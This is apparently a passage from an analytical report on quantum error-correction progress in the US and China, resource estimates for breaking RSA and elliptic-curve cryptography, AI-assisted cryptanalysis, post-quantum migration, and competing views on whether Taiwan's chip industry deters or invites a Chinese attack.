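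The size of the grid sets the code's distance, d, which is the smallest number of physical errors that could change the stored information unnoticed. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, and a distance-7 code can correct any three. A code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, which is 17 at distance 3, 49 at distance 5 and 97 at distance 7.

More qubits also mean more places for something to go wrong, so a larger code helps only if the physical qubits are good enough. The relation is approximately

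logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ p_threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate. If p is half the threshold, each increase of two in distance halves the logical error rate. If p is twice the threshold, the same increase doubles it. "Below threshold" therefore means that adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit better instead of worse. Physicists express the benefit as Λ (lambda), the factor by which the logical error rate falls when the distance grows by two. Any Λ above 1 is below threshold, and a higher Λ means fewer physical qubits for each logical one.

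### Google's Willow and China's Zuchongzhi

Google was the first to cross the error-correction threshold, using Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits. Its team stored a logical qubit at distances 3, 5 and 7 and measured how often the stored value changed. The error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each increase in distance, to 0.143 per cent per round of checks at distance 7. The distance-7 logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. On a 72-qubit chip, the team also decoded a distance-5 code in real time.

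Google Quantum AI found a possible obstacle to lowering error rates further. The team reached much lower error rates with a simpler code that corrects one kind of error at a time, but about once an hour a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits together. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion rounds, and the team did not know what caused them.

The leading Chinese group is at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei, under the physicist Pan Jianwei. *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (2024) reports that the group's 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0 surpassed an earlier Google result in random circuit sampling, a test of raw processing that has no practical use and was chosen because ordinary computers struggle with it. In December 2025 the group published an error-correction result from a newer chip,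 the 107-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.2, which ran a distance-7 surface code with a Λ of 1.40. Quantum Computing Report (2025), a trade publication, described the group as the first outside the United States to get below the error-correction threshold and took the result as a sign of parity with Google.

Calling the two chips equal overstates the Chinese result. In *China's Zuchongzhi 3.2 Crosses the Error Correction Threshold* (2025), the consultant Marin Ivezic points out that the Chinese group did not claim a logical qubit that outlived its best physical one, or a decoder that worked in real time. The Chinese chip's lower Λ also means it would need many more physical qubits to break codes, which Ivezic says requires a logical error rate of around one in a trillion. If both chips started from Willow's error rate at distance 7 and kept their present Λ, Google's would reach that rate at distance 63,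 with about 7,900 physical qubits for each logical one. The Chinese chip would need distance 133 and about 35,000. Neither figure is a forecast, since both teams expect better qubits, but the gap shows how many more qubits a chip needs when its error rate is only just below the threshold.

The USTC group does have a way to suppress one kind of qubit error with less wiring than Google uses. Qubits sometimes leak out of their 0 and 1 states into higher energy levels, and a leaked qubit spreads errors to its neighbours. Google clears leakage with pulses that require extra control lines into the refrigerator. The USTC group instead uses microwave signals like those that already operate the qubits, and cut leakage 72-fold over 40 rounds of checks. Less wiring would be an advantage in a machine with many thousands of qubits, if the group can also bring its error rates down.

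### The results of 2026

The strongest error-correction result of 2026 came from Quantinuum, an American and British company that uses trapped barium ions instead of superconducting circuits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a Λ of about 12 on the company's 98-qubit Helios machine. At distance 7, Helios had three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, or about five errors per million rounds. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives Willow's error rate as 0.0772 per cent, roughly half the figure in Google's paper, but Helios's rate is far lower than either.

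| Machine | Physical qubits | Qubits in the distance-7 code | Λ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (Google) | 105 | 101, including 4 to remove leakage | 2.14 | Google Quantum AI |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 (USTC) | 107 | 97 | 1.40 | Ivezic |
| Helios (Quantinuum) | 98 | 73, in a different code | 12 | Lavasani and colleagues |

With a Λ of 12, the rough calculation above gives about 660 physical qubits for each logical one. But a round of checks probably takes several milliseconds on Helios, judging by the decoder times Quantinuum reports, compared with 1.1 microseconds on Google's chips. A calculation that takes days on a superconducting machine could therefore take years on a trapped-ion machine, unless the trapped-ion machine does much more in parallel.

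IBM and the University of Chicago ran a sampling problem on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. IBM (2026) describes the task as beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The team designed the problem so that they could detect errors during the run. Like random circuit sampling, the task has no direct use, but its 2,415 two-qubit operations between logical qubits make it one of the largest logical computations so far.

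A quantum computer has to operate on logical qubits as well as store them, without losing their error protection. Most of these operations are Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate easily. The quantum advantage comes from adding carefully prepared "magic states". In October, Google reported demonstrating magic state cultivation, a more efficient way to make these states, on its own hardware (Rosenfeld and Gidney, 2026, *Bringing the magic*).

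The Chinese group carried out a complete set of Clifford gates on Zuchongzhi 3.2, the first time anyone had done so on superconducting qubits. *Science* published the work, *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), on 4 December. The two single-qubit gates had average fidelities of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The gate that links two logical qubits reached only 0.643, but that was enough to prove they had become entangled. The whole experiment used distance-3 codes. Zhu Xiaobo, one of the group's leaders, said that simulations show clear gains from larger codes only if physical error rates fall to about half their present level, according to the newspaper China Science Daily (王, 2026, *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑*).

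For comparison, Quantinuum's error rate per two-qubit logical gate was about 0.07 per cent at distance 3 and 0.007 per cent at distance 5. The tests differ, and the Chinese figure includes errors from preparing and reading out the qubits, but these differences are probably too small to explain the gap.

On the public record, American firms lead with more than one kind of machine. quantum.security, summarising Ivezic's work, puts China about a year behind but adds that Chinese papers may trail the country's real abilities by 18 to 24 months because of internal review and classification. Outsiders cannot easily check that lag. American companies also hold back work, so secrecy makes the size of the gap uncertain but doesn't show that it is smaller.

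### Why code-breaking is the main prize

Quantum computers may eventually help chemists and materials scientists, but those benefits would spread through trade, as they do with other lab equipment. A quantum computer that could break codes would give its owner a secret advantage over everyone else until they changed their ciphers.

RSA, one of the most common systems for protecting internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A user publishes the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone can encrypt a message with it, but decrypting the message requires the primes. In the common RSA-2048 version, the product has 617 digits. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, and needs much shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems.

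Two computers usually use RSA or an elliptic curve to agree on the AES key that encrypts the bulk of their data. Shor's algorithm can break that exchange, though not AES itself, so a spy who recorded their traffic could recover the key and decrypt the data. The same attack would let the spy forge digital signatures, including those used to verify software updates.

Secrets that must be kept for many years are therefore at risk before any such machine exists. Intelligence agencies can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and the NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting it, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

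### How large a machine it would take

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer fell from around a billion in 2010 to around a million in 2025, mostly because of better algorithms and error-correcting codes. Gidney and Ekerå calculated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that 20 million noisy qubits would be enough. Craig Gidney, of Google, cut the number to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), though the computation would take longer, just under a week. That design needs 1,399 logical qubits and about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that account for most of the running time.

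Gidney's million-qubit estimate assumes better qubits than Willow's. At Willow's present Λ, the 1,399 logical qubits would take about 11 million physical ones by the rough calculation above, not counting those needed to make magic states.

Estimates published in 2026 are lower because they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates fewer than 100,000 qubits using quantum low-density parity check (QLDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. It assumes that the machine can react to its error checks within 10 microseconds. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives a higher number, partly because it puts the decoding time for these codes at 30 to 100 milliseconds, thousands of times longer. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the lowest estimate,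 using superconducting "cat" qubits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error in hardware.

| Target | Physical qubits | Design, with running time for some | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 20 million | Superconducting grid; 8 hours | Gidney and Ekerå |
| RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Superconducting grid; under a week | Gidney |
| RSA-2048 | About 500,000 | Linked modules of atoms | *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* |
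| RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | QLDPC codes | Webster and colleagues |
| RSA-2048 | 22,593 | Cat qubits; 3.14 days | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Superconducting, surface code | *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) |

Each row assumes a different machine, so the rows don't show successive improvements to one design. Even the smallest machine would have about 200 times as many qubits as Willow or Zuchongzhi. Given these figures, though, it is unsafe to wait for a million-qubit machine before worrying.

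A quantum computer would probably break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites an estimate by the firm Initio Intelligence that breaking the curve Bitcoin uses would take 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates on a machine with roughly 1,400 to 2,000 logical qubits. Breaking RSA-2048 takes more than 200 times as many gates on a similar number of logical qubits. Researchers publish most of these designs openly, so teams in Hefei can use improvements made in California or Sydney.

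### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which replaces RSA and elliptic curves with methods that Shor's algorithm does not break. The American standards agency, NIST, published its first such standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. China is choosing its own standards.

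Replacing the old ciphers is slow because they are built into browsers, bank terminals, satellites and the certificates that authenticate websites. Under NSA rules, every new commercial product for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026). In its advisory of 2 December, the agency told operators to list where they use cryptography, replace certificates, upgrade software and decide what to do with systems they cannot upgrade.

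A quantum computer that can break today's encryption becomes less valuable for spying as systems migrate to quantum-resistant encryption, though it could still decrypt traffic that spies have already recorded. A government that expects its rivals to finish migrating by the early 2030s has a reason to want such a computer before then.

### AI as a second way to break codes

Work in 2026 showed that AI might break ciphers without a quantum computer. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company released papers on lattices that included a faster quantum attack, though the speedup applies only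 at key sizes far larger than any in use.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working independently and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that protect the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, according to the Greek translation of the statement in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not reveal how they found the weaknesses, and they moved their own switch to post-quantum encryption up to the first half of 2027, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. They recommend the same switch as the remedy, so the weak methods are probably among those it replaces, which include RSA and elliptic curves.

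Jim VandeHei of Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The companies said in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) said this apparently confirmed that the tests were continuing.

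The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking ciphers, because the world is choosing new ones and can still discard weak candidates. That argument holds for the new standards but is less reassuring about old encrypted traffic, which a model could expose as thoroughly as a quantum computer would.

### Money and export controls

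The Chinese state funds most of the country's quantum research. The acknowledgements for Zuchongzhi 3.0 list a national Innovation Program for Quantum Science and Technology and money from Anhui province, Shanghai and the city of Jinan. Ivezic puts cumulative Chinese government investment at $15 billion but gives no source. The US Congress authorised about $1.2 billion over five years in the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, but the two sums are not comparable, because Google, IBM and private investors pay for much of the American effort. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, also wrote in 2022 that government laboratories dominate in China and companies in the United States.

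In 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set a national goal of being first in quantum computing by 2030, with cryptography among the priorities. It also noted that outsiders can see little of the Chinese programme.

Both governments also restrict trade in quantum technology. Washington put QuantumCTek, a Hefei company whose staff are among Lin's co-authors, on its export blacklist in 2021. In September 2024 it began requiring licences to export quantum computers that meet certain thresholds for size and error rate, powerful refrigerators for them and some chips that work at very low temperatures. Beijing has limited exports of quantum encryption since 2020 and restricts travel by strategic scientists, according to quantum.security. The American controls did not stop the Zuchongzhi 3.2 results, though they may have delayed them or made them more expensive.

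### Where Taiwan comes in

The leading quantum computers can be built without any parts from a 3- or 5-nanometre fab. The critical features on a superconducting qubit chip are about 100 nanometres across, so a university clean room or a small specialised plant can make the chip. Google, IBM and the USTC group do not need TSMC for their qubits, and they are limited by material quality and defect control, not transistor density. Trapped-ion machines need electrode chips with even coarser features.

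The hard-to-replace equipment for quantum computing comes from outside Taiwan. Superconducting chips work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, inside dilution refrigerators. The Finnish company Bluefors is the best-known supplier of these, but Chinese firms, including QuantumCTek, now make their own. Machines that use ions or atoms need very stable lasers and precision optics, which come mostly from Europe, the United States and Japan. If quantum computing has a chokepoint, it is more likely to be the supply of cooling equipment or lasers than anything made in Taiwan.

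Taiwan matters for the ordinary electronics around the qubits. Many control systems use programmable chips that AMD designs and TSMC makes on older processes. The Google, USTC and Quantinuum teams also used neural networks to decode errors, presumably trained on AI chips. But a laboratory with a hundred qubits needs few of these chips and could stock up in advance. A machine with a million qubits would need many more, and if qubits in silicon transistors become the leading design, advanced fabs could become important, though Intel has its own.

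Analysts who cite both AI and quantum computing as reasons Taiwan matters are therefore right only about AI. Losing Taiwan's fabs would do little direct damage to either country's quantum programme for some years. Breaking codes with AI, however, takes large amounts of computing power. If the labs are right that more computing power could break today's ciphers, the United States has the better chance of getting there first, and it would rely on chips from Taiwan to do it.

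## The view that chip dependence protects Taiwan

The "silicon shield" is the oldest of the five views, and it began as an argument more about computers than chips. Craig Addison, a Hong Kong-based writer and former editor of *Electronic Business Asia*, set it out while Washington was considering missile defences for East Asia. Addison (2000) wrote in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that Taiwan already had some protection whatever the Americans decided, because the digital economies of the United States, Japan and other rich countries ran on silicon-based hardware, and Taiwan was a leading producer of it. His book *Silicon Shield* followed in 2001.

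### How the argument changed

Addison later summarised the book's theory on SemiWiki, a chip industry website. He wrote that Taiwan made 90 per cent of the world's IT products at the time, so the United States would defend the island out of self-interest. The figure is doubtful because his own article had ranked Taiwan third in IT hardware, behind the United States and Japan. He may have been thinking of a few products that Taiwanese firms dominated.

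He compared Taiwan's electronics with Kuwait's oil, which helped bring the United States into a war after Iraq invaded in 1990. The comparison supports only part of his theory, because American interest in the oil did not stop Iraq from invading. Saddam Hussein either did not expect the American response or did not fear it enough. A great power's need for a small country's exports can be a reason to defend it without preventing an attack.

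By 2009 Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta had moved much of their laptop and phone production to China. Addison changed the argument in a documentary that year, saying that China was now part of the same production system, so attacking Taiwan would be self-destructive. Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", the Taipei Times reported.

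Recent versions of the argument are broader. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, says the shield links Taiwan's security to the stability of the world economy, which gives all the major powers a reason to prevent a war. It cites Bloomberg's estimate that a large war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, nearly 10 per cent of global output. That estimate covers every country and every kind of disruption, so it gives little indication of how much China would lose from the chips alone.

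### Chinese restraint and American intervention

Addison's book and his documentary describe two different mechanisms. In the documentary, China holds back because a war would cut off chips it needs. This is deterrence by punishment, and it works only if Beijing expects that loss and considers it worse than going without Taiwan. In the book, China holds back because it expects to meet American forces, which is deterrence by denial. That works only if the United States would rather fight than lose the chips, and Beijing knows it.

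AI has made American companies more dependent on Taiwan, since TSMC makes most of the chips for the data centres they are building. Chinese companies have become less dependent because they can no longer legally buy the best of those chips. The shield therefore relies more on Washington than it did in 2009, which is close to how Addison's book described it.

Taiwan's chips give the United States a strong reason to prevent a Chinese invasion, but a weaker one to fight after the fabs have stopped. In August 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", according to the Taipei Times. He meant this as a deterrent to Beijing, but if he was right, American forces that arrived after the invasion began could not save the chip supply. A blockade is different, because it could leave the fabs undamaged, and breaking it would restart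 production.

### The foreign suppliers behind TSMC

In *The Chain of Peace* (2026), political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten dispute the usual explanation of how chips protect Taiwan. They argue that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would be tempted to invade, because it could seize the fabs, run them and reach the frontier at once. China cannot do this because the fabs depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and an invasion would not give it control of the companies that supply them.

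Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers overlapped their shields to cover the whole group. The formation opens if some soldiers lower their shields, and the network has a similar weakness. Pham and Scholten worry in particular about Europe. The Trump administration has strained relations with European governments through tariff threats, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has courted them. The most important chokepoint is in the Netherlands.

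This theory holds that the kind of trade matters much more than the amount. Pham and Scholten write that a country exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more vulnerable than one exporting $1 billion of lithography optics that nobody else can make. Buyers can get steel elsewhere, and an invader can keep a captured steelworks running.

The theory combines two claims. The first is that China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's fabs. The evidence for this is good, at least for the first years after an invasion, but how long Chinese engineers would take to get the fabs running without foreign help is disputed. The second is that war would cut China off from foreign chipmaking equipment and software. This claim is weaker because China is already partly cut off. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, so China has no EUV supply to lose. It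 would lose access to older lithography equipment, spare parts and the American chip design software that the Trump administration let it buy again in July 2025.

Even if the first claim is right, the prospect of useless fabs would deter only a government that wants the fabs. If Beijing had political reasons to attack, it would be disappointed to find the fabs useless, but that prospect probably would not deter it.

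### The study of past crises

Pham and Scholten tested the general theory in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026). A global value chain is a production process spread over several countries. The 2023 conference version, which has the same title, explains that trade in these chains differs from other trade in how much the goods rely on inputs from abroad. Taiwan's chips are an extreme case, while crude oil is near the other end of the range because whoever holds the wells can keep pumping.

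The published study covers all international crises and examines which of them escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers code each case for the presence or absence of several conditions, such as heavy trade overall or heavy trade in goods with foreign inputs, then list the combinations that occur and look for those that regularly accompany the outcome. The theory would be supported if, for example, crises between countries in the same value chains rarely escalated, regardless of how much they traded in other goods. Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains are pacifying "on the whole", and add a case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

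The method finds patterns of conditions but does not estimate an effect size, so a government can't use it to work out how much a given chokepoint lowers the chance of war. It also starts from crises, so it misses disputes that trade may have calmed before they became crises. Countries in the same value chains are often rich or allied with each other, which gives them other reasons not to fight. The analysis can separate out those reasons only if the researchers code for them.

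The biggest difficulty with this view is that almost no past crisis resembles the one over Taiwan. Chipmakers began using EUV machines in volume production only around 2019. The conclusion about Taiwan therefore rests mostly on the theory and the chip case study. The case study has only one outcome, that there has been no war so far, and other causes could explain it.

### When trade prevents war and when it causes it

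The view that chip dependence protects Taiwan rests on an old idea, that war costs more when it interrupts valuable trade. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds the evidence for this idea strong and suggests that trade reduces hostility long before a dispute turns violent. It also sets out the realist reply. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can use trade to coerce the other. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin extended the point, arguing that dependence makes countries feel vulnerable and that vulnerability leads to conflict.

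Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, applied the optimistic argument to modern production. He argued that production networks now cross borders, so an army that occupies one country captures only part of a network and gains less from conquest than it once would have. Pham and Scholten accept this but think it is incomplete. In their account, the deterrent is the few inputs with no substitute, and production that is merely spread across countries may not deter anyone.

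Dale Copeland's "trade-expectation theory" explains why dependence sometimes leads to war. He argued in the 1990s that leaders look at the trade they expect in the future, not the trade they have today. In simplified form, a country that stays at peace can expect

value of trade = p × B − (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the trade continues, B is the benefit if it does and C is the cost of being cut off. Suppose that attacking would certainly end the trade. The attacker would then suffer the full cost, −C. Subtracting that from the value of staying at peace gives the price of attacking, in lost trade:

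price of attacking = p × (B + C)

If B and C are both 10 and leaders are 90 per cent sure that trade will continue, the expected trade loss from going to war is 18. If they are only 20 per cent sure, it is 4. The second figure is lower because leaders expect to lose the goods anyway, even though the country needs them just as badly.

Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer, and in December Japan went to war, partly to seize the oilfields of what is now Indonesia. Pham and Scholten answer that oil was a special kind of good because Japan could take the wells and use them. China could not replace its lost trade by taking TSMC. That removes one motive for war, but it does not restore the restraint that fades as p falls. The two theories are therefore compatible, and a Chinese government could see no profit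 in capturing the fabs but little to lose by attacking.

Yuleng Zeng, a political scientist at the University of Salzburg, argues in *Microchips and sneakers* (2024) that the peaceful effect of trade in strategic goods depends on the balance of power between the two countries and can disappear. Selling shoes benefits both countries without changing much else, but selling advanced chips may also strengthen the buyer's army, which gives the seller a reason to stop.

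### Russia and Ukraine as a test

Pham and Scholten use Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to show that the volume of trade is a weak deterrent. Russia sold large amounts of oil and gas to Europe, invaded anyway, and then redirected much of its energy to other buyers without great disruption. They also point out that Moscow stood to gain traditional resources in Ukraine that a conqueror can extract, including farmland, oil, gas and neon.

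Some evidence from Russia's war in Ukraine fits this theory, but other evidence counts against it. Russia also depended on foreign chokepoints. Its airlines flew Western aircraft, its weapons contained Western chips, and TSMC made processors designed by Russian firms until it stopped after the invasion. Russian leaders invaded in February 2022 despite the risk of losing all of this. They may have expected a short war and mild sanctions. If so, the lesson is that a chokepoint deters only when the attacker believes others will use it. Russia later obtained many of the chips it wanted through third countries, but it would be much harder to obtain an EUV lithography machine the size of a bus that way.

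Ukraine's neon exports pose a problem for every version of the silicon shield argument. Before the invasion, Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon that chipmakers needed for the lasers in older lithography machines. This gave it something close to a chokepoint in the chip industry, but that did not stop Russia from invading or bring American troops into the war. Chipmakers got by on stockpiles and other suppliers. Pham and Scholten could reply that neon was replaceable. But governments and companies learned that for certain only after the war began, and Beijing might also overestimate how easily it could do without a supplier.

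### How Taipei uses the argument

Taiwan's government has made the "silicon shield" part of its foreign policy. Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase as president in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*. In 2022 the economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, backed Mark Liu's comments and warned that the world would suffer if anything happened to Taiwan. Lai Ching-te's current government wants to make the island indispensable to other democracies in AI as well as chips.

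Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* calls this "tech diplomacy", aimed at both rich countries and partners in the Global South. Even countries that do not recognise Taiwan use its chips. As early as 2001, Addison wrote in the Taipei Times that China could restrict Taiwan's diplomacy but had been unable to stop its rise as a technology supplier.

Taiwan no longer relies on chips alone to deter Beijing. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reported in November that it was also betting on drone swarms, though its plans faced political and commercial obstacles. Drones would deter an attack more directly than chips, by sinking ships, and their use would not depend on another country's decision to fight.

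If the shield works through American intervention, closer US-Taiwan ties should strengthen it, because an attack would hurt more American companies and more of them would press Washington to prevent one. The Stimson Center and the Council on Foreign Relations both favour deeper US-Taiwan cooperation in AI. The two industries are already close, as Nvidia's many Taiwanese partners show. In the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*, Kharis Templeman and Oriana Skylar Mastro write about deepening cooperation through semiconductors, and Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, writes about using semiconductors to deter Beijing jointly.

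Taiwan's importance as a chip supplier can also work against it. The more persuasively Taipei argues that the world can't manage without its fabs, the more its customers worry and the more they spend on fabs elsewhere. Other governments could decide to rely less on a supplier in such a dangerous place. And many of the countries that need Taiwan's chips would never send troops. Their dependence matters for sanctions, which could deter China by threatening punishment but would not make a landing any harder.

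### Whether Beijing would weigh the cost

Critics of the shield say it assumes that China's leaders will treat Taiwan as an economic question. *Regional Peace and Conflict*, a University of California, Irvine, dissertation that compares Cambodia, Indonesia, Vietnam, Ethiopia, Kenya and Tanzania, concludes that value chains can't guarantee peace, because leaders who place little value on economic gains can override them. None of the six countries has an industry like Taiwan's, but the finding is about leaders' priorities, and a more valuable industry would not help if a leader cared mainly about something else. Pham and Scholten themselves say that keeping the value chains intact would not rule out a war.

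Supporters of this view often point out that China has not attacked Taiwan. Scott Huang, a researcher at the bureau that runs Hsinchu Science Park, told the Daily Maverick (2025), a South African newspaper, that without semiconductors China would probably have attacked "much earlier". He called this a guess, and better evidence is hard to find. China also did not invade between 1949 and 2000, when Taiwan had no significant silicon shield, and for most of that time China lacked the ships to try. The American defence treaty, the American navy and China's own priorities could explain the peace even if chips played no part.

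Chip dependence has also not protected Taiwan from pressure short of war. China began large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit, in the same week as Mark Liu's CNN interview. Pham and Scholten think that supply chains could help against blockades and similar measures if governments made clear in advance which Chinese actions they would retaliate against and which reversals they would reward. No government has published such a list for chips, and the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea would find it difficult to agree on one.

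### China's shrinking access to the chips

The case for Chinese restraint has weakened since the United States began to cut off China's chip supply. American export controls ended Huawei's access to TSMC in 2020 and have since restricted sales of the best AI chips to any Chinese customer. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its list of restricted companies. In Copeland's terms, each of these measures lowers p. For the chips that China can't buy at all, p is zero, so China would not lose access to them by attacking.

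China still depends on Taiwan's chips, but much of that dependence has moved abroad. Chinese companies rent large numbers of American AI chips in foreign data centres. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, so an attack on the island would do considerable harm to Chinese AI companies even under the present export controls. China also buys large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery, and the controls mostly don't restrict these chips.

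China's leaders cannot count on keeping access to any advanced chips. In January, Washington agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and by June it had cleared the chip for about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. By November it was restricting chip rentals in Asia. Because the policy changes this often, Beijing has little reason to value future access, even when current access is good.

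China's progress in making its own chips would weaken the restraint further by lowering C, the cost of being cut off. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030, and argue that the testudo holds as long as China needs foreign machines and software. They want Washington to prolong that period with narrow export controls that have expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They also accept a TSMC fab in Arizona, which would still depend on suppliers in allied countries, but oppose rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States.

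Pham and Scholten's advice depends on when war is most likely. They assume that the risk is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades, and they admit that analysts who expect the greatest danger soon might prefer to keep a technological lead now. The American half of the shield does not depend on China's access in the same way. Even if China bought nothing from Taiwan, the United States would still need the island's chips as long as most of TSMC's advanced fabs and packaging plants remained there.

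## The view that the factories are a prize worth seizing

Some people think China's need for Taiwan's chips makes an attack more likely, because a government that cannot buy the chips it wants may try to take the factories that make them. Supporters of the silicon shield theory think the same need makes an attack less likely.

Chen Wenling, chief economist at a research group under China's main economic planning agency, said in 2022 that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan" and "we must seize TSMC" (The Japan Times, 2022). She also wanted to stop TSMC from completing its planned transfer of production to the United States, according to eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions, says economist*. This was one economist's answer to a hypothetical question, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

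### What control of TSMC would be worth

In *Annexation of Taiwan* (2024), Gabriel Collins, of Rice University's Baker Institute, and Andrew Erickson, of the US Naval War College, make a detailed case that Taiwan's fabs would be a valuable prize. They argue that if the fabs survived and kept running, Beijing could reserve the best chips for companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which export controls now prevent from buying them.

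China would not need Nvidia's cooperation, because it could have TSMC make Huawei's designs. Even a badly run TSMC might help, because Huawei's share of AI chips was so small in 2025. If TSMC made AI chips at a tenth of its 2025 rate, all for China, it could still more than double Huawei's supply.

Beijing could also ration chips to the rest of the world. Collins and Erickson suggest that it might sell only to buyers who accepted Chinese control of Taiwan or shared their technology. Companies that could not buy the chips would have to use older ones, which are expensive to run. By their estimate, 28-nanometre chips use about seven times as much electricity as Nvidia's H100 for the same work. Some companies might instead rent computing power from Chinese cloud firms, which would then hold their data.

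Collins and Erickson compare this leverage with Russia's leverage over oil. Russia supplies roughly 10 per cent of the world's crude, and Western governments were reluctant to cut it off even after it invaded Ukraine. TSMC had 55 per cent of the contract chipmaking market when they wrote, and its customers would struggle to find another supplier.

Control of Taiwan's fabs and their staff would give China about half of the world's chipmaking capacity and almost all of the most advanced capacity, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022). *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), estimates that a takeover would raise China's share of logic chips below 22 nanometres from 2 to 43 per cent. The gain would be somewhat smaller now, because China would not capture TSMC's new fabs abroad.

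### Taking the company without invading

All of these gains require working fabs, which an invasion is unlikely to secure. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution told the news site Rest of World, in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* (2026), that fighting or sabotage would most likely wreck the fabs before Chinese troops could capture them.

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a takeover in which no soldier enters a fab. The scenario begins in May 2027 with live-fire exercises all around Taiwan. Xi Jinping assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments, and the coal and gas for the power plants that serve the fabs, are safe. Beijing orders aircraft bound for Taiwan to land first in China, and ships to stop for inspection. Insurers warn shippers away, food and fuel run low, and more Taiwanese begin to favour a deal. The White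 House does not send forces through the exercise zones.

On 1 August, China's state chip fund and SMIC offer to buy 51 per cent of TSMC, a stake that would cost about $153 billion. TSMC's market value has fallen to $300 billion, from $700 billion before the exercises. In return for the stake, Beijing promises to protect all traffic to the island.

Collins and Erickson call this scenario improbable but very dangerous, because Washington would have to fire the first shot to stop what looked like ship inspections and a share sale. Their 2024 paper compares it to Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia just before the Second World War.

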